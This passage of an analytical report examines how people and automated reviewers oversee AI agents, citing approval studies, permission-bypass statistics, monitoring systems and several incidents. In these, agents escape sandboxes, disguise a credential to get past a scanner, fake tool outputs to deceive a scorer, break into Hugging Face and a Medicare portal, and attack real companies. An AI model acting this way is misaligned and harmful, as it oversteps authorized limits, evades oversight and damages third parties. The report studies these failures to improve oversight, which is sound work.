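The rules did badly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which deferred the decision. When the assistant then asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw every action. Only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went through ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Yan's data don't show why people who had chosen to decide case by case were so permissive. The result gives a research team little evidence about an envelope that settles requests with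 numeric limits, but it is a reason to be wary of one full of clauses that send the agent back to a person.

The model in Yan's study passed all seven overreach actions to a person, but people approved 46 percent of these requests. An escalation system can therefore lose almost half its protection even when it escalates every action it should. Some of these approvals may reflect what people wanted, since the researcher decided which actions counted as overreach. In the group with advance rules, everyone the assistant asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight said yes.

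Better evidence in the prompt seems to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless in isolation. In their example, a user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and only the history of the file reveals the problem. Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four prompts:

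| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

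Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Organizing them better lowered unsafe approvals by another eight points, but with 20 people per group a difference of zero is plausible, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. Stating the combined effect didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with either version.

The volunteers also had good reason to be suspicious, since half the requests were unsafe. If the same rates held for a team with one bad request in a thousand, switching from the short description to the best prompt would add 4.7 hours of reading per thousand requests and stop 0.31 more bad ones, or about 15 hours for each additional bad request stopped. Reviewers would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests. That may be worthwhile for runs that touch private data, but it would not be for every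 file download.

Hossain and colleagues built a software monitor that tracks which files came from which, and it detected 89.2 percent of 120 planted violations. When the monitor could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent.

People can also approve a plan instead of its steps, which is closer to approving an experiment. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) assigned 248 people to four groups that supervised an assistant on six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. One group could edit the plan, another approved or corrected each step, a third did both and the last did neither. Human involvement could fix faulty plans and execution errors, but in some tasks people's edits made the plan worse. Involvement also raised mental effort, lowered confidence and did not improve people's sense of when to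 trust the assistant, perhaps because a wrong plan can read well. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. A better model would write fewer faulty plans, but those plans would be more convincing.

Reviewers' expertise may matter more than how the evidence is presented. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) describes ten experienced researchers and developers who reviewed coding agents' work with the evidence presented in three different ways. They gave 60 responses and approved nothing unsafe, even when they saw only fragments of source material. However, the people who built the tool ran the study, and it is far too small to detect a miss rate of a few percent.

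### People checking finished work

Asynchronous review depends on people finding faults in work that already looks complete. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to do them. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed the automatic checks, and in the remaining two it was wrong but passed them. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

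Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. Beginners fixed 17 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience in delegating work to agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, but part of the extra time probably went into the repair itself.

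Participants who missed a defect were usually confident, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Those who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher for the one they caught. A team could therefore learn more by asking reviewers what they checked than by asking how sure they are.

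Clearer records of the agent's work don't necessarily solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that uses a web browser. In the last study, a new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than users of the old display. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Among three earlier designs, participants found errors least often with a flowchart of the process and most often with a summary built around the task's specification. This suggests that a reviewer of a finished training run should identify what the experiment had to control for before reading the agent's account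 of what it did.

Supervising an agent has some benefit over working alone. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight web tasks alone and watched OpenAI's Operator agent do eight others, on pages that contained manipulative designs. Hossain and colleagues report that participants avoided the manipulation better when supervising, but their attention was narrower and the work took more mental effort. Deception by the agent itself is harder to detect. *Are You Sure?* (2026) gave people realistic tasks without telling them that it was a security test, and they rarely noticed when an attacker used the agent to deceive them.

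Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterward. When a silent defect came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. If the effect is real, planting a fault among a reviewer's cases would make her more careful on the next case but probably not for the rest of the day.

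## Records from teams that use these designs

In controlled tests, researchers plant the bad cases, so they can count how many a reviewer misses. Companies that run agents every day have far larger records, but nobody knows how many bad actions those records contain, and most users chose their own settings. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed figures about tools they sell.

### OpenAI's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

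When the user has turned on Codex's automated reviewer, requests to do something the sandbox doesn't allow go to a second agent instead of a person. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads a shortened record of the session that includes the user's messages, the relevant tool calls and the exact action Codex proposes. It can look up missing facts, though it rarely does, and it doesn't see Codex's private reasoning. Turning on the reviewer gives Codex no new permissions.

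Trębacz and colleagues explain that a separate agent does this job because OpenAI optimizes the working agent to complete the user's task, which gives that agent a reason to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, given the user's intent, the security policy and the likely damage. In April the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. More powerful models were better at detecting risk and judging what the user wanted in OpenAI's tests, so OpenAI probably gave up some accuracy for speed and lower cost.

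Each refusal includes a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. Codex must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. The user can override a refusal for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may refuse again.

Codex also ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. An agent could therefore continue with nine refusals in every 50 reviews, as long as no three were consecutive. In ordinary use the reviewer refuses about one request in a hundred, so a team that wanted early warning of an agent probing for gaps could set a much lower limit.

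In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask a person after the other three. Manual approval would have stopped the work 720 times, which is 240 times as often. OpenAI's general figure is roughly 200 times. The company calls the snapshot illustrative because the ratios depend on the task, the environment and the sandbox settings.

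The number of stops measures convenience rather than accuracy, since a reviewer that approved everything would have caused none. The snapshot doesn't include a count of mistakes among the 713 approvals. The sandbox settled 93 percent of the actions before any reviewer saw them. OpenAI advises teams that get too many requests to adjust the sandbox boundary first, for example by allowing one specific test command, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve routine requests.

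Employees had already found their own ways to avoid prompts. Some switched to a mode without a sandbox. A sizable minority had told Codex to allow every command that begins with "python", which lets it run any Python program it can write. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

### How people use permission prompts

Claude Code's users behave much the same way. They approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. The rate alone isn't enough to show this, because a careful reader would also approve nearly all the commands if nearly all were harmless, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99 percent. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence because they also approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

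Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. A proposed experiment is more like a plan than a shell command, since it describes work that hasn't begun and the reader usually has an opinion about it. The figure suggests researchers would push back on proposals even if they approved commands with little scrutiny. But people often reject a plan because they want a different one, so the rejection rate doesn't show how often they would find a hidden fault in a plan they liked.

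By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules for a whole programming language, which are nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule lets practically any command run without a prompt. If they are shares of those who wrote a rule, about 24 percent of all users do.

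Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have at some time bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25 percent of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

An allow-rule pre-authorizes a small set of actions. A user writes it alone, often in the middle of a task, with no budget, expiry date or second reader. When an automated classifier takes over the reviewing, users who read every prompt lose a check, while users who had bypassed permissions gain one. Auto mode further helps the second group by ignoring the broadest allow-rules while it is on, since those rules would let commands skip the classifier.

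Anthropic's employees use auto mode by default, and one of the three cases the company reports comes close to AI research. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose all three cases from the classifier's successes, so they don't show how often it fails.

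Gusto, a payroll software company, saw at least one refusal in about 10 percent of its sessions after mid-May. This figure doesn't separate refusals that prevented harm from those that blocked ordinary work, so it can't support the conclusion Anthropic draws from it, that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. At that rate, a person who runs ten sessions a day would see refusals in about one of them.

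### Two results that self-selection could produce

Anthropic reports that people at its business customers who use auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests. This may be because the agent no longer waits for them, but auto mode was optional, and developers with more work for agents have more reason to turn it on.

Suppose a company has 100 developers who merge 20 changes a month and another 100 who merge 10, and that auto mode has no effect on anyone's output. If half of the busier group and a fifth of the other group adopt it, the adopters average 17.1 changes a month and everyone else averages 13.8. The 24 percent gap comes entirely from which developers adopted auto mode.

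At the company He and colleagues studied, developers who adopted AI tools early had been merging nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues before adopting them. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer with their own earlier months, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to remove the general trend. Anthropic doesn't describe how it arrived at 25 percent.

The comparison of harm has the same weakness and a further one. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval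 contained an action at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those under the classifier. A gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their mode here too, and Anthropic advises them to check high-stakes production changes personally. Those who follow this advice do their riskiest work under manual approval, so manual sessions could contain more serious harm even if both methods stopped the same share of bad actions. But auto mode sessions probably run longer, which gives an agent more chances to do damage and would make the classifier look worse than it is.

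Another weakness is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they could differ even if serious harm were equally common in both modes. For example, each mode could have 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 of them. If the safety software flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate would be 6.3 percent. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, perhaps because refused commands look suspicious, the rate would be 2.4 percent. Readers can't rule this out because Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind took place or how many the software flagged.

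Anthropic changed the default on 14 August for individual and small-team plans, while large companies still had to opt in. Comparing the same accounts before and after that date, across all sessions and not only the flagged ones, would make self-selection a much less likely explanation for any difference. Some self-selection would remain, because people who had set their own default kept it.

### A thirty-minute rule for suspicious activity

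*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 18 August after the attack on Hugging Face, describes how the company escalates suspicious activity in its most advanced research work. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. The investigators read the tool actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events, and look for unauthorized access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards.

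OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging such activity. If a violation of a critical security boundary seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In August the monitoring covered all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and every use of Astra with tools.

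In the data-order example, software suspended the run and then called a person. Under OpenAI's rule, the run continues while people investigate, so an activity could go on for an hour after the system first flagged it. In the earlier model, if damage comes after one hour on average, a response at one hour is in time in only 37 percent of cases. In the September case that Business Today reported, a person began reading after about 18 minutes, and the model gives a 74 percent chance that stopping the run then would have been in time. OpenAI's rule offsets some of the delay by requiring a pause unless people can prove the alert is false.

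The main overhead of monitoring is compute. OpenAI estimated it at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored (the compute used to run a model to produce output), though the figure varied greatly between workloads. If the number of processors is fixed, 20 percent more compute per task means that a team can do one sixth less of that work. For a 192 GPU-hour RL run that spends all its time on inference, monitoring would add about 38 GPU-hours, eight times the average compute lost to late rejections in the earlier example. That much overhead makes sense as protection against serious harm, but not as a way to save compute. OpenAI's August post doesn't give the number of alerts or false alarms, so we can't estimate how much staff time monitoring takes or how much work it pauses.

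The system has since changed considerably. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers before a human response, the lowest being classifiers that run on every token. Frontier RL runs and internal Codex sessions now skip that layer, as NDTV Profit reported, and go straight to a model that reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. The planned limit of 30 minutes between checks matters because a turn can be long, and a review at its end would come too late. The August estimate of 20 percent predates this description, and the figure for these runs may be higher now that a full model reads all of them.

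OpenAI also sends the same reviewer a random 5 percent of the traffic its classifiers let through, in case the classifiers miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. This sample is better at finding repeated behavior than single events. An action that happens once has a 5 percent chance of being selected, while one that occurs in 50 separate places has a 92 percent chance of being selected at least once.

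The upper layers are meant to reduce demands on people's attention. The agent that investigates flagged cases can run code to check the evidence. For sensitive work, a final automated step compares the agent's record with network logs before determining whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. OpenAI replayed the July attack through the new monitors, and they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. Diario TI noted that OpenAI did this reconstruction itself and that no independent validation had been published. OpenAI already knew the attack well, so it was an easier test than a new attack would be. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations that reviewed OpenAI's internal system, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.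 They had not verified OpenAI's fixes when The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

By November OpenAI had also changed how it stops a run. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that every research job has its own identifier in Control Room, the company's central stop system. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before it returns an answer, and permission is denied if someone has stopped the job. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because machines store each permission for a short time. If Control Room fails, all requests fail until it recovers. This already applied to frontier research, and OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest.

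Control Room also accepts stop orders from the monitoring model, so a pause no longer has to wait for people to finish a half-hour investigation. Every job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case before it can run. OpenAI has combined escalation with advance approval for a class of work that it had earlier allowed to start with less scrutiny. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools and acknowledged that its new requirements slow down model releases.

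### Review at a company that doubled its output

The company in the study of 802 developers makes software that businesses use for customer support. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for AI coding tools without limits on use. It reached the goal, but only in the tenth month. He and colleagues tracked what happened to review over the same period:

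| Measure | Before the rise | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. Given these shares, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. There were also one and a half times as many reviewers, so each commented on roughly as many changes as before. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while that person's silent approvals doubled. Each reviewer therefore did about as much close reading as before, or at least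 as much commenting, and most of the additional changes received no written comment.

The share of changes that developers later reverted declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Their data don't cover outages and can't show whether the code is becoming harder to maintain. The company may also have applied its "created by AI" label mostly to safer changes.

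An AI research team will probably get less help from such signals. When a software change causes problems for customers, they tend to complain and someone reverts it. But a faulty experiment produces a plausible number, and the wrong conclusion may stand until another experiment happens to contradict it. The error is more likely to last if fewer people read the work, because fewer will have a reason to look for it.

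The closest evidence from AI research comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that output grew while human review comments per line of code fell. The rate was far lower for the accounts of automated agent fleets. If agents wrote more lines, comments per line would fall even if reviewers worked as hard as before, so this finding fits the pattern at the software company. Comments per line measure how thinly reviewers spread their attention, and only indirectly how much they understood.

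Anecdotal statements from the laboratories suggest the same. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff now have little choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first produced, whereas people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code at Anthropic, published a scale of AI adoption that puts the company at step three, moving toward step four. At step three, people manage by exception, and automated reviews serve as guardrails. At step four, hundreds or thousands of agents run, and Claude starts most of them.

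Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these steps checks whether anyone understands the work. Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research uses a definition in which a person supervises and approves outputs but doesn't have to understand them. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick finished pieces of work, such as an experiment and its conclusions, and question the people responsible, who must answer without help from AI. If the people can't explain the work, development that depends on it stops until they can. As in asynchronous review, work would start without delay and only a sample would be checked, but the auditors would test people's understanding. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make staff more careful. Nobody has yet shown that such audits work in an AI laboratory.

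### Merged code, interruptions and the speed of research

A 200-fold drop in interruptions speeds up work by much less than 200 times, because the agent's own work takes time. If each of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot takes 30 seconds, the actions take about 83 hours. If a person answers each of the 720 prompts in one minute, the prompts add 12 hours, and removing nearly all of them makes the work 1.14 times as fast. If each answer takes ten minutes, the prompts add 120 hours, and the work becomes 2.4 times as fast. A slow automated reviewer reduces the gain. OpenAI tracks the delay its reviewer adds but published no figure.

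The benefit of the automated reviewer is clearest in long overnight sessions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions overnight, manual approval at the snapshot's rates would stop it almost at once and leave it idle until morning. The automated reviewer would stop it on about one night in four. The benefit is much smaller for a researcher whose agent spends the night waiting for a three-hour training run to finish, or who has to correct the agent anyway, as people did in more than half of OpenAI's longer successful tasks.

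Merged code is a somewhat better measure because it counts finished work. He and colleagues tested whether developers had gamed the target and mostly ruled it out. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, the numbers of new features and fixes both grew, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Under their strictest comparison, AI use raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46, well below the doubling in the raw numbers. Some of their other methods gave smaller effects for AI adoption, and one gave an effect that chance could explain. The gain was concentrated in newer code, and spending on the tools per pull request rose more than tenfold over nine months.

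Even an accurate count of merged changes measures only activity. An experiment that shows an idea doesn't work can save a team months without producing a merged change, while an agent can get a change merged that adds an unnecessary option to the training program. The records from OpenAI, Anthropic and the software company therefore support the claim that these designs let agents produce more code with less waiting, but they don't show whether anyone reached a correct answer sooner.

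Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, comes closer to the research use. It runs agents overnight that try to raise the score on an evaluation and leave finished pull requests for people to review in the morning. When an agent makes many attempts, a higher score can come from luck. If the agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, and random variation moves each score by about 0.3 points, the best one will look about 0.75 points better than the starting version. A reviewer who reads only that pull request cannot see the other 99. Someone has to test the winner again on data the agent never used, and the time this takes would not show up in records of interruptions or merged code.

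## Incidents in which review came too late

The earlier calculations used invented values for detection lag. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents, all during research or testing, in which their agents went beyond what people had authorized. Some of the disclosures include enough dates to measure the lag. For each incident, the useful facts are what people had authorized, what the agents did, how long a person took to find out, and what anyone could still undo.

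### Research results on a public site

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. In an internal evaluation, the model attempted the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to lower the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model.

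The model had permission to do this research but could post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the contest's instructions were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and used it to submit the result. Earlier models had given up when they hit the same barrier.

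OpenAI closed the pull request "quickly" but doesn't say how long that took. By then, several contestants had seen the method. Six successive records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cited the pull request. One of the six came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest, so one company's agent had picked up a method from another company's agent. The leak did little damage because the method improved results on a small public benchmark. If the model had published a secret method for training frontier models, closing the pull request would have done just as little to contain it.

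OpenAI draws its main lesson from another episode with the same model. While solving a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner no longer recognized it, and wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was getting around the scanner.

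OpenAI concludes that each step in a long task can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A reviewer therefore has to ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed. The model in this example also gave a simpler warning sign by trying again right after a refusal. A reviewer might have approved the second attempt if they saw it alone, but seeing the refusal too would have made the model's aim fairly clear.

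OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole record of a session. The monitor can suspend the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated all the misses as low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on a machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, so its low rating was partly due to luck.

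### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software. The company had authorized each agent to attack its assigned target, without internet access or contact with other agents. The agents could install software packages through an OpenAI-hosted service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents were clearly instructed to use one specified weakness in the target and told that any other approach would fail.

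Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. From 8 July, agents exploited flaws in the package service to reach the internet and used the service as a message board. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, using credentials that strangers had left exposed online and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

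METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. Many already had the right answers but expected the scorer to reject any they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its own systems, and on 20 July staff found that the two companies were investigating the same stolen credentials. The agents had first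 obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, nine days earlier.

People at OpenAI had seen earlier signs, though:

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The warning did not reach the leaders of the July response |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that used the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
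| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken administrator control of the package service | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |

Agents took administrator control on the evening of 26 June, and by the next day the people on call knew that a test run was misusing the service. They learned of it in time to act but misjudged what they saw. Although stopping that run might not have prevented the July attack, which grew out of later runs, a fuller investigation might have led OpenAI to keep the tests closed. The company concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

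OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it hadn't turned them on for these tests. The 30-minute rule for responding to alerts came afterward.

Some of the damage was reversible. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt the compromised cluster and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Nobody could take back the copied data, some of which the agents had placed in public datasets.

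The agents' training was also hard to undo. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, so training strengthened the behavior. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common during a run that contributed to the model behind the attack. A team can discard the result of a flawed experiment, but if a reviewer finds that a training run has rewarded cheating, the team may have to discard the model. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack and of the models derived from it.

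Later review also depends on accurate records, and some agents tried to falsify theirs. METR found faked tool outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. An agent could appear to run one command while it ran another. The cases METR found were small tests meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. METR's team spent six days on site and relied on AI agents it considers unreliable for most of the reading, so it may have missed subtler cases.

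### Files on an Australian Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. The task allowed internet use, and the agent visited a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal blocked some of the agent's requests and that the agent found a way around the blocks. It opened public and non-public files. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

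The dates come from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The breach happened on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face attack. It notified the Australian agency 30 days after that, on 10 September, by writing to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. The government had not detected the breach either, and the prime minister said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

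The 30-day delay matters because OpenAI could not repair the portal itself. Detection lag ends when someone able to stop the harm learns of it, and for some kinds of harm that person works at the organization the agent broke into. The delay seems to have done little harm in this case, since the government described the impact as relatively minor. But the agent also wrote files to an internal server, and neither side has said what they contained. If those files had given outsiders a way in, it would have stayed open for 84 days before the agency heard of it.

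### Three breaches in Anthropic's security tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, a Claude model broke into real systems, affecting three organizations.

Anthropic had authorized the models to solve capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a machine to find a hidden piece of text. Its prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where the models could look. The environment was actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided it.

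In four runs, Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. Mythos 5 used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

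The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognized that the target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into these differences because the three cases weren't a controlled comparison. Still, they show that a team can't rely much on an agent to notice that it has left the test.

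Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest of the three dates from April, so Anthropic found it 85 to 114 days after it happened. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. PyPI's security system had removed the package automatically, which limited the damage long before anyone knew about it. The review missed the incident from January.

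The table sets out the cases, with blank cells where no figure or account is public.

| Incident | What people had authorized | What the agents did | Lag before the company knew | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT contest | Research, with results on Slack only | Posted the results on GitHub | | The post, but not others' use of the method |
| Hugging Face | Isolated security tests | Ran code on 41 servers and copied private data | 9 days | Stolen access, but not the copying |
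| Medicare portal | Online research on medical spending | Opened non-public files and wrote files to a server | 54 days | |
| Anthropic, company with the same name | Simulated break-in | Took credentials and reached live data | | |
| Anthropic, PyPI package | Simulated break-in | Published a package that ran on 15 systems | | The package's availability, but not its use of stolen credentials |
| Anthropic, wide scan | Simulated break-in | Broke into one application | | |

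### Whether prior approval would have prevented them

Approving each run in advance probably would not have prevented any of these incidents. The runs were ordinary, the people responsible wanted the results, and the dangerous part wasn't in the plan.

Human review had already failed to prevent harm to Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff looked at an ExploitGym run on 27 June and let it continue, and they let the tests resume on 7 July after finding a serious compromise. Both times, they had more evidence than a request form would contain. More approvals by people who knew as little would have done little except add delay.

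The Anthropic incidents pose a different difficulty. An approver would have shared the agent's false belief that the environment was sealed, and breaking into machines was the task. At four minutes each, reading all 141,006 requests would have taken about 9,400 hours, and nothing in the six that went wrong would have stood out. A single network check before the first run would have revealed the open connection. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Like approving a request, this is a human decision made before work starts, but it concerns the environment, and a team makes it once for thousands of runs.

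The NanoGPT leak also had a cause that someone could have found beforehand. The contest's instructions and the company's gave different places for the results. A person who read both before approving the project could have told the model to ignore the GitHub step, though the model might still have submitted the result.

Approval of individual actions is a stronger safeguard, but only if the agent's action triggers a request. The NanoGPT model reached GitHub through a gap in the sandbox, which triggered no request. The Medicare agent already had internet access, so its visits to the portal crossed no boundary that OpenAI had set. A rule that triggered a request when an agent kept trying after a refusal would have suited both that case and the case of the disguised token. But websites routinely refuse automated visitors, so such a rule would produce many false alarms unless it also took into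 account what the agent tried next.

Mythos 5's run is the one in which a person watching each step would have had the best chance of noticing a problem. To publish its package, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which at first seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number. Anthropic writes that a human participant who had to go to such lengths would likely have realized that this was no longer just an exercise.

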